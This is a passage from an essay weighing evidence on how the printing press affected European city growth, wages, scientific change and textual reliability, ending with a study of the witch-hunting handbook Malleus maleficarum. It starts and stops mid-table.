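| Venice | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| London | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| Wittenberg | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| Amsterdam | −3.00 | 0.95 |
| Paris | −14.25 | 0.12 |

Dittmar takes this as evidence that Mainz was special. It is at least evidence that distance from Mainz is a better predictor of which cities got a press than the other distances are. Taken literally, the Paris figure means that a press would have reduced a city of a million people to less than one person. Figures like that usually come from dividing by something close to zero, in this case the link between distance from Paris and having a press. The test provides less evidence about whether distance from Mainz influenced growth in some other way.

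### A critique of the instrument

The economist Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, challenges the whole method, and knew of no earlier paper that had re-examined the Mainz instrument. One objection is that by 1480 printers were working in more than 120 cities across what are now twelve countries, so a town that wanted a press could probably find a printer much closer than Mainz. Zhao therefore doubts that distance from Mainz still held anyone back by 1500.

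The other objection is statistical. Things that vary across a map tend to vary smoothly, so almost any of them will correlate with distance from almost any point. Zhao demonstrated this with an imaginary country. She placed a "true centre" at random, made an outcome depend entirely on distance from it, then picked a second point at random and tested whether distance from that point seemed to matter. It did in 94 percent of 100,000 trials. Economists have used distance from Wittenberg, Martin Luther's base, to explain which German cities became Protestant. Zhao tested 25 other places, and distance from 24 of them also appeared to explain it, including Rome and Vienna, the two centres of Catholic power.

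Zhao did not rerun Dittmar's numbers, and her objection does not fully apply to them. Her imaginary outcomes contained no random noise, which makes even a faint pattern look significant, whereas real city growth is very noisy. Dittmar had also done the kind of placebo test that Zhao recommends, and he found no effect for his placebo cities, whereas she found one for hers.

But two of Zhao's points do apply to Mainz. Dittmar controls for latitude and longitude, which together determine a city's distance from Mainz, so it is unclear what the remaining effect of distance means. Zhao also cites recent work on how strongly an instrument must predict adoption before the usual confidence intervals are reliable. The F statistic is the common measure of this strength. The old rule of thumb was at least 10, but the newer threshold is more than 100. The figure for Mainz is 20.7, so the confidence interval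 for the Mainz estimate should be wider, and its lower end is already almost at zero.

The simple estimate of 0.19 log points is safer to use. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.31, and the association it measures remains after many controls. The Mainz result is weak evidence that the press caused the growth, and it is too imprecise to show that the true effect was larger.

### Migrants and wages

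Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18 percent of all European city growth between 1500 and 1600, or 68 percent if one uses the Mainz estimate. Both figures assume that a press in one city did not slow the growth of others. He gives evidence for this in an appendix, but it is a large assumption. Suppose two neighbouring towns have 10,000 people each, a press opens in one, and 1,000 people move there from the other. The towns now have 11,000 and 9,000 people, a gap of 0.20 log points. This gap is slightly larger than Dittmar's main estimate, even though the towns' combined population has not changed.

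This is an extreme case, since many migrants came from the countryside, and cities without presses did grow on average. But those cities might have grown more if printing towns had not drawn people away. To the extent that this happened, it would help explain how presses could have a large effect on cities but no visible effect on the economy as a whole.

Comparing countries removes most of this problem, because people who move between two Dutch towns stay in the Netherlands. Baten and van Zanden compared eight countries from 1450 onwards, using the number of new editions per person in one half-century to predict how real wages would change by the next. They used wages rather than population because they wanted to know why some countries escaped the trap in which better techniques feed more people without making anyone richer. Real wages fell in most of Europe during these centuries but roughly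 held steady in England, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Countries that produced more books per person later had faster wage growth. After allowing for other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in book production went with wage growth about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Richer people buy more books, so prosperity could have increased book production instead. To guard against this, Baten and van Zanden used an earlier version of their paper to predict each country's book production from its book production half a century before and its literacy rate, and the link with wages remained. This might not persuade a sceptic, because a country with good schools and prosperous merchants in 1550 probably still had them in 1600.

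They also tested whether book production per person between 1750 and 1800 predicted growth in income per person from 1820 to 1913, adding countries such as Japan, China and the United States. Yearly output ranged from 538 new editions per million people in the Netherlands to almost none in India. A country that produced ten times as many books per person as another typically grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster.

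The wage results rest on only 54 observations, and Dittmar notes that the wages are partly simulated and that modern borders did not match the economies of the time. A more basic problem for studying the press is that all eight countries had printing almost from the start. They differed in how many books people wanted and could read, which is why Baten and van Zanden present their count of books as a measure of skills. Their result suggests that countries with many readers did well, but it does not show what happens when a country gets the press.

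### Ports and merchants

Almost all of the growth advantage of cities with early presses came from ports. Dittmar split his 202 cities with complete records into 45 ports and 157 others. Among the ports, those with early presses had an advantage of 1.39 log points in the sixteenth century, enough to make a city four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Among the other cities, the advantage was 0.10 log points and not statistically significant.

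Only 16 of the 45 ports had a press, so a few unusual cities could strongly affect the result, and the confidence interval is wide, from a little under twice the size to about nine times. The figure also measures each group against its own growth in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck. If the future printing ports suffered especially badly then, their later advantage would look larger than it was. Dittmar left out all the English cities and found that the general pattern does not depend on London. Printers were not choosing ports for their growth, since only 36 percent of ports had an early press, compared with 43 percent of other cities.

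He attributes the difference to what merchants could learn from print. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Books like it used worked examples to teach readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits among partners. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a merchant records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Printers issued hundreds of such manuals between 1480 and 1550.

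An inland shopkeeper could learn the same arithmetic from the same manual, but had fewer chances to use it. Carrying goods by water was far cheaper than by land, so a merchant in a port could trade with more distant places, in more currencies and with more partners, and gained more from knowing how to keep accounts. If this is right, the press did little for a city's growth by itself. It raised the value of skills that were useful where trade was already possible. Few cities were therefore close to the average of 0.19, which combines a few ports that gained a great deal with many inland towns that gained little or nothing.

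Baten and van Zanden, however, found that a country's intercontinental trade did not help to predict its wages after allowing for books and institutions. The two results need not conflict, since most of a sixteenth-century port's trade was with other parts of Europe, but together they make the explanation less certain than it would be from the port figures alone.

### Which books mattered

If merchants' manuals were the reason, cities that printed more of them should have grown faster, while printing more sermons should have made no difference. Dittmar and Seabold (2019) tested this in *New media and competition* and found that business education books were linked to city growth. Their earlier draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), covers more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600 and reports no robust link between growth and any other kind of printing.

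Growing cities might have printed more manuals because they had more merchants to buy them. The researchers needed something that changed the supply of manuals but not the demand, so they used the deaths of printers. Close to 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm, and where there were several, the owners often agreed not to compete. When an owner died, these arrangements tended to break down and new printers moved in. *New media, competition and growth* (2015), an earlier paper on the same subject, found that output fell sharply at the dead owner's firm but rose in the city as a whole.

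After a printer who specialised in merchants' manuals died, his city produced more manuals and grew faster. The deaths of other printers had little effect on manuals and none on growth. This is better evidence of cause than distance from Mainz, because the year in which a particular printer dies has little to do with his city's prospects. Dittmar and Seabold also found that young people in Germany who were finishing their education when such a death disrupted the local trade were more likely to become prominent in middle-class occupations, though not in the church or the nobility. The main weakness is that, outside German-speaking cities, Dittmar and Seabold could identify a death only if the firm survived it.

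Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, independently reached a similar result using a longer period and a different method. He matched 5.5 million library records of books printed between 1450 and 1800 to cities in ten countries, not including Italy. He then tested whether each city grew faster after periods in which its printers had produced more books. Because this compares each city with itself, permanent advantages such as a good harbour can't explain the result. Book production predicted growth, and the strongest links were for books on technology and finance, followed by medicine and history. Religion and literature, which made up most of the books, had no robust link. Queiró knew the subject of only 12 percent of the titles and estimated the totals from those, so the results for single subjects are less certain than the overall one.

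Science books as a whole did not predict growth either. Books on chemistry and geology did, about as strongly as those on technology and finance, and Queiró connects the chemistry and geology books with the chemical industry and coal mining of the eighteenth century. Books on physics and biology did not predict growth, so a city's printers could publish important new work in astronomy or anatomy without the city growing any faster over the next century.

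## How long printed science took to change

Economic growth is a poor guide to when science changed, so historians have looked at scientific books instead. Early printers issued few of them. *Febvre and Martin on the Coming of the Book*, an extract from a standard history of early printing, estimates that about 10 percent of the books printed before 1501 were on scientific subjects, compared with 45 percent on religion.

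The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin doubted that the press had "hastened the acceptance of new ideas or knowledge". Printers made long-cherished beliefs more popular and gave new authority to old mistakes, and readers kept trusting the usual authorities even after new discoveries. Their best example is the exploration of the Americas. In 1493 printers in Barcelona, Rome, Basel and Paris issued Columbus's letter about his first voyage. Yet outside Spain and Portugal, only a small circle of scholars, merchants and courtiers took much interest in the discoveries until about 1550, more than fifty years later.

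Eisenstein accepted that printers mostly reproduced old texts, but asked where the new theories had come from. She expected that scholars who could compare many old books would first combine old ideas in new ways and later create entirely new systems of thought. She also granted that the press spread a lot of nonsense. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of mystical writings that were supposedly by an ancient Egyptian sage but that scholars later dated to the third century AD.

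The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Febvre and Martin were writing about how quickly people accepted a theory, and Eisenstein about how somebody thought of it in the first place. Cheap old books could have helped an astronomer form a new theory and then made it harder to persuade anyone else. If Eisenstein was right, old texts should have appeared in new combinations before new theories did. If Febvre and Martin were right, printers should have kept selling the old theory long after a rival was available.

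### A medieval textbook in print

Around the middle of the thirteenth century, Johannes de Sacrobosco, who taught in Paris, wrote a short introduction to astronomy that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. His *Tractatus de sphaera* became the standard text at European universities, and students still used it in the seventeenth century. *The Emergence of Epistemic Communities in the Sphaera Corpus* (Valleriani, Kräutli and colleagues, 2019) covers 359 printed editions of the treatise and of books closely modelled on it. Printers in 41 European cities produced them between 1472 and 1650, mostly in Latin and in small, cheap formats for students.

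Writers of the time did not cite one another as modern scientists do, so the researchers could not trace influence through citations. They instead divided the books into "text parts", each at least a paragraph long and covering one subject completely. A part might be Sacrobosco's treatise, a commentary on it, a letter of dedication or a poem. They found 563 parts, and 239 of them appeared again in a later year.

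They then treated each edition as a point in a network. They linked an older edition to a newer one if both contained the same part, translations of the same part, or commentaries on the same part. An edition's influence was the share of all later editions it linked to. If an edition linked to 110 of the 200 that came after it, its influence was 55 percent.

Editions printed before 1488 scored about 15 percent. A Venice edition of 1488 scored 55 percent, and most new editions resembled it for the next four decades. The next big changes came from Wittenberg, the centre of the Protestant Reformation, where the printer Joseph Klug also worked for Martin Luther. Klug issued a small edition in 1531 that scored 34 percent and an enlarged one in 1538 that scored 59 percent. Each began a family of similar books, which the researchers call an epistemic community. Printers in the Catholic cities of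 Venice, Paris and Antwerp took up material from Wittenberg.

Klug's books contained very little new science. The 1531 edition added a letter by the reformer Philipp Melanchthon defending the study of astrology, a short poem of his, and a chapter by the astronomer Regiomontanus that had been in print since 1496. In 1538 Klug included an anonymously expanded version of Sacrobosco's treatise, Sacrobosco's guide to the church calendar, a poem for memorising feast days, and a chapter from a work the astronomer al-Farghani wrote in Arabic in 833. Valleriani and colleagues conclude that novelty came mainly from combining texts in new ways, and that publishers contributed more of it than authors did.

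That is close to the first stage Eisenstein described. But commentary remained the normal way to carry on a scientific debate in these textbooks, although she thought print had ended the era of the commentator. The new combinations also did not lead to her second stage, since none of the books argued for a different kind of cosmos.

The researchers' choice of books partly explains this. They collected works that contained or closely followed Sacrobosco, so a textbook that abandoned his universe would not have qualified. But their choice does not explain why production of these works peaked so late, between 1560 and 1585, when Copernicus's rival theory had been in print for decades. The late peak is good evidence for Febvre and Martin's view.

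Valleriani and colleagues also suggest that knowledge in these books lasted about ninety years unless somebody reprinted it, because few links are longer than that. This conclusion is weaker because most of the editions date from the middle of the period, so long links would be scarce anyway. Even if every book were linked to every later one, only about 9 percent of the links would span more than ninety years.

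### Quick copying and slow change

*Evolution and transformation of early modern cosmological knowledge* (Zamani, Tejedor and colleagues, 2020), a second study of the collection, also linked books that left out Sacrobosco's text but covered his subjects in much the same order. It found five main communities of books and a small sixth one. The largest had 131 books, mostly commentaries on older works. Another, with 52, grew out of Klug's 1538 edition.

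The researchers were most interested in a community of 85 rewritten textbooks, which they credit with lasting innovations. One was a 1535 book in Spanish by Francisco Faleiro on navigation and the way compass readings drifted on ocean voyages. The 85 books had few links to earlier editions but many to later ones. However, the method links two rewritten textbooks simply because both derive from Sacrobosco, and this type of link joins 3,312 of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85. So the result shows that rewritten textbooks remained popular, but it is poor evidence that later authors had learned anything from Faleiro.

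A text could spread across Europe in two years, but only if printers elsewhere thought it would sell. In 1549 a Frankfurt printer published a set of questions and answers to help students prepare for their astronomy exam. A Wittenberg edition followed in 1550 and a Paris one in 1551, and printers reissued the Paris version another 17 times by 1573. By contrast, a summary of astronomy published in Rome in 1537 remained almost unknown for about twenty years before it became influential.

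The astronomy taught to students changed much more gradually. A preprint of the same study, *Evolution and Transformation of Scientific Knowledge over the Sphaera Corpus*, describes a "smooth and slow transformation" lasting more than 80 years, in which textbooks across Europe became more alike and more mathematical. It also argues that a later edition can matter more than the first, because many ideas became influential only after repeated printing. If so, historians who date a change by first editions will usually date it too early.

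The textbooks also contain thousands of numerical tables, too many for anyone to compare by eye. For *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), Eberle, Büttner and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to recognise single printed digits. The program then counted how often each pair of digits, such as 25, occurred on each of 9,793 pages, and grouped pages with similar counts as probable copies of the same table. Its counts agreed well with those from hand-annotated pages.

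Tables from Wittenberg were unusually uniform, presumably because the authorities there controlled science teaching. Tables from Venice, which printed for many markets, varied much more. Across the whole collection, variety fell sharply between 1540 and 1560. But the drop disappeared when the researchers excluded one group of tables, which came from the books of Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician. In those years, at least, the tables became more uniform largely because one successful author kept reissuing his work.

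Tables of climate zones show old and new knowledge side by side. Ancient geographers had divided the habitable world into seven zones according to the length of the longest day, with the northernmost reaching roughly as far as Paris. Explorers had since found people living well beyond these limits, so some textbooks printed a new table with 24 zones that stretched from the equator to the polar circle. The new table spread mainly through editions that also printed the old one. Eberle and colleagues think it benefited from its connection with an authoritative tradition, though the most popular textbooks may simply have included as many tables as they could. Either way, the old material helped the new table reach students, whereas Febvre and Martin might have predicted that it would keep the new table out.

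### Who read Copernicus

*De revolutionibus*, in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth and the other planets move around the Sun, was printed in Nuremberg in 1543, with a second edition in 1566. The novelist Arthur Koestler later called it "the book that nobody read", and it certainly had far fewer readers than the geocentric textbooks. If each edition in the Sphaera collection ran to about 1,000 copies, as Eberle and colleagues assume, printers made about 350,000 of these textbooks. The two editions of *De revolutionibus* probably totalled about 1,000 copies.

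The Harvard astronomer Owen Gingerich spent thirty years finding out whether Koestler was right. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Copernicus Quest* (2003), he began in 1970, when he found a first edition in Edinburgh with notes in the margins from beginning to end. From the handwriting and the initials on the binding, he identified the annotator as Erasmus Reinhold, the professor of astronomy at Wittenberg. Gingerich then set out to examine every surviving copy, and by 2002 he had described 276 of the first edition and 325 of the second. He estimated that the printers had made 400 to 500 copies of the first and 500 to 550 of the second, so between 57 and 67 percent of the two editions combined still exist, compared with about 3 percent of all fifteenth-century books.

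The notes in the margins of the surviving copies convinced Gingerich that Koestler was wrong. They are better evidence of reading than survival alone, since an expensive book that nobody opens may last well. The notes also show a network of teachers and pupils across different universities, so personal contact helped to spread what astronomers learned from the book.

But people could read Copernicus without agreeing with him. Reinhold wrote few notes beside the early chapters, which put the Sun at the centre, but commented with enthusiasm on the technical ones. In 1551 he published the *Prutenic Tables*, the first astronomical tables computed on the Copernican system, yet *The Book Nobody Read*, in the London Review of Books, calls him a "non-believer". An anonymous note at the front of *De revolutionibus* had made it respectable to use the theory without believing it, by presenting it as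 a device for calculation. A short work by Reinhold also appeared in twelve of the geocentric textbooks between 1545 and 1629.

A few readers went further. Thomas Digges, England's first Copernican, wrote on the title page of his copy that "the common opinion errs". Michael Maestlin annotated another copy, and his pupil Johannes Kepler published an openly Sun-centred book in 1596. Specialists were using Copernicus's mathematics within eight years of publication, though most of them took much longer to accept his universe, if they ever did. Eberle and colleagues write that his work remained largely overlooked for a long time, which may be true of students and educated people in general.

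### The birthplaces of famous scientists

*How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2019) extends the evidence beyond Copernicus and astronomy, using data on nearly 40,000 people whose biographies appear in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers recorded where and when each person was born and used software to sort them by occupation. Relative to the world's population, births of such people stayed level for some 1,500 years, then rose by more than 50 percent around the time printing arrived. The researchers found no such rise when they looked only at politics, religion and the humanities, which had produced famous people long before the press.

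They then compared European cities, using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, as Dittmar had. Cities that had a press by 1500 produced more famous scientists and artists, but not more famous political leaders. Among cities that printed, those that started earlier also tended to produce their first famous scientist earlier. The comparison with political leaders is useful because a rich or well-connected city might be expected to produce more famous people of every kind.

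Zhao's objections to the Mainz method apply here too, perhaps more strongly, since the researchers argue that the method works without adjusting for other differences between cities. The researchers also count people born between 1450 and 1550 in one place but start from 1400 in another, which would include people already fifty when Gutenberg's press came into use. A birthplace can also be far from where someone worked. The study would credit Copernicus to Toruń, where he was born, although he was a canon at Frauenburg and had his book printed in Nuremberg.

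The biggest problem is that the evidence relies on modern fame. If two astronomers were equally good, but one had 300 copies of his book printed and the other left three manuscripts that all burned, Wikipedia would have an article about only the first. Printing would then seem to have produced a scientist when it only preserved his name. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues accept much of this. Their main argument is that each medium favours the people whose work suits it. They found that in the twentieth century, countries with more televisions produced more internationally famous sports players, but not more famous scientists. Few people would take this as evidence that television improved the players' skill.

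They did find a similar jump among more than 3,000 people listed in printed encyclopedias, so the result does not depend on Wikipedia alone. But those encyclopedias' editors also relied on surviving records, and print helped records survive. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the press changed whom people remember, and weaker evidence that it increased the number of discoveries.

### Choosing where to stop the clock

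The table measures the effect lag from 1500, when printers had set up in about 205 cities. It also gives the time since 1450. The dates for Galileo and the microscopist Robert Hooke come from a UCLA course book on the history of books.

| Year | Event | Years after 1450 | Years after 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450 | Gutenberg's press comes into use (approximate) | 0 | – |
| 1472 | First printed edition of Sacrobosco | 22 | – |
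| 1500 | Presses in about 205 cities | 50 | 0 |
| 1538 | Klug's enlarged Wittenberg textbook | 88 | 38 |
| 1543 | Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* | 93 | 43 |
| 1551 | Reinhold's *Prutenic Tables* | 101 | 51 |
| 1596 | Kepler's openly Sun-centred book | 146 | 96 |
| 1610 | Galileo observes the surface of Mars | 160 | 110 |
| 1650 | Last edition in the Sphaera collection | 200 | 150 |
| 1665 | Hooke identifies cells | 215 | 165 |
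| 1687 | Newton's *Principia* | 237 | 187 |

In astronomy, the lag after 1500 could be anywhere from 43 to 187 years, depending on which event marks the change. Copernicus's theory appeared in print in 1543. Specialists were calculating with it by 1551, and one of them was openly defending it by 1596. Universities took much longer to give up the old textbook. Anyone who thinks a theory needs a physical explanation might choose 1687, when Newton's *Principia* explained the motions of the planets by gravity. All of these endpoints are defensible, so any claim that science took "a century" or "two centuries" to respond to the press depends on which one the writer chose.

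Hindsight makes the choice harder. An astronomer drawing up this table in 1600 would have ended it with Kepler and might have put the lag at about a hundred years. People now extend it to 1687 because they know Newton succeeded. If they had picked a science that changed later or hardly changed at all, the press would seem to have worked even more slowly.

The dates also do not show that printing caused any of these events. If the same table started with Columbus's voyage of 1492, *De revolutionibus* would appear 51 years later, but that would not prove that the voyage led to the book. The climate tables do show, however, that exploration changed what astronomy students learned.

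Jara-Figueroa and colleagues list three possible reasons for a link between printing and famous scientists, and all three apply here. The press may have helped scholars make discoveries. Scholars may have attracted the press, as they did at the Sorbonne. Something else, such as growing wealth, may have encouraged both. The later events also had causes that did not exist in 1500. Galileo needed a telescope and Hooke a microscope, and by 1665 scientists were forming academies and starting journals.

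Reinhold's copy of Copernicus is better evidence of cause than the table, because it documents the steps between cause and effect. The binding is dated 1543, the margins contain his corrections to the calculations, and he published his own astronomical tables in 1551. He might still have managed without a press, since a copyist working at Eisenstein's rate of two books a year could have made him a manuscript in about six months. But the other 400 or so copies of the first edition would have taken that copyist two hundred years.

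## Did printing correct errors or spread them?

Reinhold wrote his corrections to Copernicus in the margins of one copy, but the same errors remained in about 400 others. Printing had spread the errors along with the theory. Whether printing made knowledge more reliable overall depends on the kind of error.

A copying error is a mistake made while reproducing a text, such as a compositor setting a 6 as a 9. A false claim is already wrong in the author's original, so even a perfect copy repeats it. Sacrobosco's textbook would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe even without misprints. Print could therefore make copies more accurate while giving false claims more readers.

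Suppose an astronomical table contains 1,000 numbers, and anyone who copies it gets one number in 200 wrong. The first scribe makes five mistakes. The second repeats those and adds about five more, and by the tenth copy in the chain about 49 numbers are wrong. A compositor setting the table in type with the same error rate also makes five mistakes, but if the printer makes 500 copies, they all contain the same five, so one short list can correct them all.

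Printing also made errors harder to detect. Scribes who work separately make different mistakes, so a reader who compares two manuscripts can often tell that one is wrong. *Corrections* (Silva 2015) describes how scholars in the ancient world routinely checked texts this way. Two copies of the same printed table would contain the same five mistakes, so a reader could find them only by checking a different edition or a manuscript, or by redoing the calculations.

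### Fixity

Eisenstein thought preserving texts was possibly the most important thing the press did. She called this fixity, which meant both that a text survived and that its copies stayed the same. Before print, readers wore out the manuscripts they used, and many of the rest were lost to damp, fire and theft. Each handwritten replacement added new mistakes. Historians had wondered why astronomy advanced so little in the 1,800 years between the Greek astronomer Hipparchus and Copernicus. Eisenstein found it more surprising that ancient astronomers had ever kept enough records to advance at all.

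Lucretius's poem was nearly lost in this way. The manuscript that Poggio found has since disappeared. Somebody had copied it, but Eisenstein considered the poem's survival uncertain until a printer issued an edition in 1473.

Once a text was safe, each new edition could improve on the last. She pointed out that Erasmus could publish a list of errata, but St Jerome, who had translated the Bible into Latin more than a thousand years earlier, could not, because his readers owned differing manuscripts and no single list would have suited them all. She expected the greatest benefit to come from maps, diagrams and tables, since a scribe who could copy a description of a coastline word for word might still be unable to draw it.

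### Two sets of tables

Astronomy is a good test of this argument. In 1483 a printer in Venice published the Alfonsine Tables, a thirteenth-century work for predicting the positions of the planets. From 1551 astronomers could also buy Reinhold's *Prutenic Tables*, which were based on Copernicus's work. In August 1563 Tycho Brahe, a sixteen-year-old Danish student in Leipzig, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass very close to each other. The Alfonsine Tables had the date wrong by about a month, and the *Prutenic Tables* by several days.

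An errata list could not have fixed either prediction, because the theories and measurements behind them were wrong. Printing helped by making it easy for a student to own both sets of tables and notice that they disagreed, but he had to observe the sky to find out which was more accurate.

Tycho then spent decades measuring the positions of stars and planets, and Kepler used the results in his much more accurate *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627. Kepler also used logarithms, which John Napier had published only in 1614. Eisenstein cites this as evidence against Febvre and Martin's view that print did little to speed up the acceptance of new ideas. The example of logarithms supports her, but 144 years still passed between the first printed tables and Kepler's. Saturn takes about 29 years to orbit the Sun, so printing could not have made a full set of observations available much sooner.

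Accurate copies could also go unused. In 1569 Gerard Mercator published a world map on a new projection, but the projection remained little known until Edward Wright published rules for constructing it in 1599.

### Misprints and errata lists

Real editions were less uniform than the example of the 1,000 numbers assumes. According to Silva, printers checked pages at the start of a run and as it continued, rather than producing a complete trial copy first as a modern publisher would. When somebody found a mistake, the pressmen stopped, the compositor corrected the type, and printing resumed. Paper was expensive, so sheets already printed with the mistake usually went into finished books.

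Few copies of an edition were therefore identical. If a book were made from 20 large sheets, and the printer corrected each one once, halfway through the run, every sheet would exist in two versions. A binder picking sheets at random could then produce more than a million different books, and an edition of 500 would probably not contain two identical copies.

Printers sometimes admitted that uncorrected leaves remained in their books. Early Printed Books' *errata list* describes a notice in a 1586 book of emblems, which says that most of the mistakes were corrected during printing but that many leaves still have them. An owner would have had to check his own copy for each listed error.

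Printers seem to have invented the errata list. Silva dates the first known example to an edition of the Roman poet Juvenal, published in Venice in 1478. Readers had to make the corrections themselves. The University of Cambridge quotes a preface that asks them to "amend with thy pen", and a psalm book of 1640 invited them to correct any other faults they noticed. Many did, but the historian Henry Bennett, whom Silva cites, thought most gave up within the first fifty or sixty pages.

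Some mistakes were too big to correct with a pen. *Printer's Errors* describes a book in which the printer repeated a whole page and left out another. In a 1610 Geneva Bible, "Judas" appeared in place of "Jesus" in one passage, and somebody pasted a slip of paper over the word. In 1631 the English king's Bible printer left "not" out of the seventh commandment, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery," and he had to pay a fine.

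Eisenstein used this "wicked Bible" as evidence of standardisation, since scribes could never have made the same slip in so many copies at once. But the mistake was unusually easy to catch, because readers knew the commandment by heart. A wrong digit in a table of planetary positions would be harder to notice and might last for decades.

A smaller example comes from her own two-volume book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), which expanded her early conjectures. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought her thesis about science was probably true, but noticed that *Ad Lectorem* ("to the reader") was misprinted as *Ad Lectorum* five times on two pages. The misprint reached everyone who bought that printing, though those who also read the review could correct it.

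### Piracy and distrust

The historian Adrian Johns thinks Eisenstein credited the press itself with a reliability that people had to create. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, a short piece about his research, he explains that early printers were craftsmen who expected to interpret an author's words and did not feel bound to reproduce them letter by letter. Authors who wanted control had to supervise the printing themselves. Printers also copied one another's books without permission. By around 1525, Johns writes, unauthorised printers were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of Luther's own.

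A reader could not tell from the title page whether the named author had approved the contents. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, reading notes on Johns's book *The Nature of the Book*, quotes his observation that people who complained of piracy nearly always complained of something else too, such as corruption of the text or theft of credit. An altered book could ruin an astronomer's or a chemist's reputation.

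Johns returns to Tycho, whom Eisenstein had used as an example of fixity. The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book* recounts that Tycho printed his observations at his own castle and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities. Tycho would hardly have needed to control every step if printing alone had guaranteed a reliable text, and few other astronomers had the facilities to do the same.

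On this account, books became trustworthy because people made rules and enforced them. Guilds kept registers of who owned which text, governments licensed printers, and scientific societies had members vouch for new work. In a review of a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, Johns (2006) says uniformity also had to be achieved in this way. He agrees with McKitterick that early print introduced a great deal of variation, and that readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worried about how fast it multiplied mistakes. McKitterick's book continues to the mid-nineteenth century, when steam presses were spreading. If both are right, the press was widely used for centuries before printed books became as reliable as people now expect them to be.

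However, piracy widened access. Whiki's *Siskin and Warner 2010*, a set of notes on a later collection of essays, quotes the remark that "cascades of reprints carried ideas across Europe". An unauthorised edition could have more misprints than the original and still be the only one a reader in a distant town ever saw.

### The exchange of 2002

In the February 2002 issue of the *American Historical Review*, Eisenstein (2002) defended her account in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, and Johns (2002) replied in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. Williams (2004) summarises both sides in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein found that she and Johns agreed more than some reviewers had suggested, but objected that he treated the move from manuscript to print as if it had hardly mattered. She also accused him of jumping hundreds of years, from the first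 print shops to the steam-powered factories of the nineteenth century. Johns answered that he too considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He wanted to supplement her book, and credited preservation to "printing put to use in particular ways".

Part of the quarrel comes from treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one. In 1968 Eisenstein called fixity a "basic prerequisite" for the rapid advance of learning, but a prerequisite can be present without the result. The pirated Bibles and altered texts that Johns describes show that the press did not guarantee reliable books, but Eisenstein had not quite said that it did. The historian Blair Worden, in *Pens and Heads*, a review of Johns's book, also thought that she had argued her case less insistently than Johns implied.

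Evidence that scribes could keep texts stable would do more damage to her argument. In an early review, quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, Anthony Grafton objected that she "minimizes the extent to which any text could circulate in stable form" before print. Medieval universities, for example, had scribes reproduce approved copies of set texts. If good rules could make manuscripts reliable, the rules deserve some of the credit she gave to the press. But it was much easier for a university to supervise the copying of a few textbooks for its own students than the copying of every book in Europe, so the press probably still made a large difference.

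### Printing without books

Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, accepts many of the criticisms of Eisenstein but argues that her main claim is even stronger than she realised. He thinks both sides have concentrated too much on books. Printers produced sheets, many of which never became part of a book. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences in 1454 and 1455. Each was a form with blank spaces where a clerk wrote the buyer's name and the date. Governments soon copied the idea. After Parliament granted Henry VIII a tax for a war against France in 1512, Cardinal Wolsey ordered printed forms to help collect it.

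Stallybrass concludes that printing's most radical effect was to make people write by hand. The errata list fits his argument rather well, since it was another printed sheet that required people to write, in this case to correct their copies.

Forms avoid many of the problems that Johns found in books. A printer can check a single page more carefully than a thick volume, and a tax office has good reason to insist that every copy be the same. Eisenstein herself suggested that historians should pay at least as much attention to Gutenberg's indulgences as to his Bibles. But Stallybrass's best figure for the small share of books in the trade, 14 percent of the value of British print production, comes from a 1907 census, centuries after Gutenberg. His argument is also more about administration than knowledge, since a clerk could fill in an indulgence correctly whether or not its claims about purgatory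 were true.

### A handbook for witch-hunters

In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum* in Speyer, Germany, the first printed handbook for finding and trying witches. Europeans had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but courts had seldom prosecuted it. The book described witches as part of a conspiracy with the devil and urged ordinary judges to use torture, hearsay and indefinite detention against them. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

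An accurate copy of this book was more dangerous than a garbled one. Its readers included educated people. Early editions carried endorsements from the theologians of Cologne University, along with a papal bull and an imperial decree, and by the 1520s it was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries. Frasca-Spada and Jardine's *Books and the Sciences in History* quotes Kepler, who in 1606 praised the new theology, new jurisprudence and new medicine that the abundance of printed books had made possible. But educated people had no simple way to tell which of the new ideas would last.

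*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) tested whether the handbook helped to start trials. It suggests that such ideas spread in two steps. First, officials read the book or hear about it, and begin to see local quarrels and misfortunes as signs of a conspiracy. They may still hesitate, because trials are expensive and could go badly. Then a nearby city holds a trial, which makes the new theory look practical and respectable.

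The researchers collected data on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1679, though their main analysis stops at 1650, when their catalogue of printed books ends. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. After the first edition of the *Malleus*, printers issued 13 more by 1520 and another 15 between 1574 and 1620. That makes 29 editions, but the statistics use 28. For each city and year, they estimated the odds of a first trial from the number of editions in the previous ten years, recent trials elsewhere, the city's place in the trade network, its form of government, religious battles and the weather. "One step" in the table means one standard deviation above the average.

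| Factor | Comparison | Odds of a first trial |
|---|---|---|
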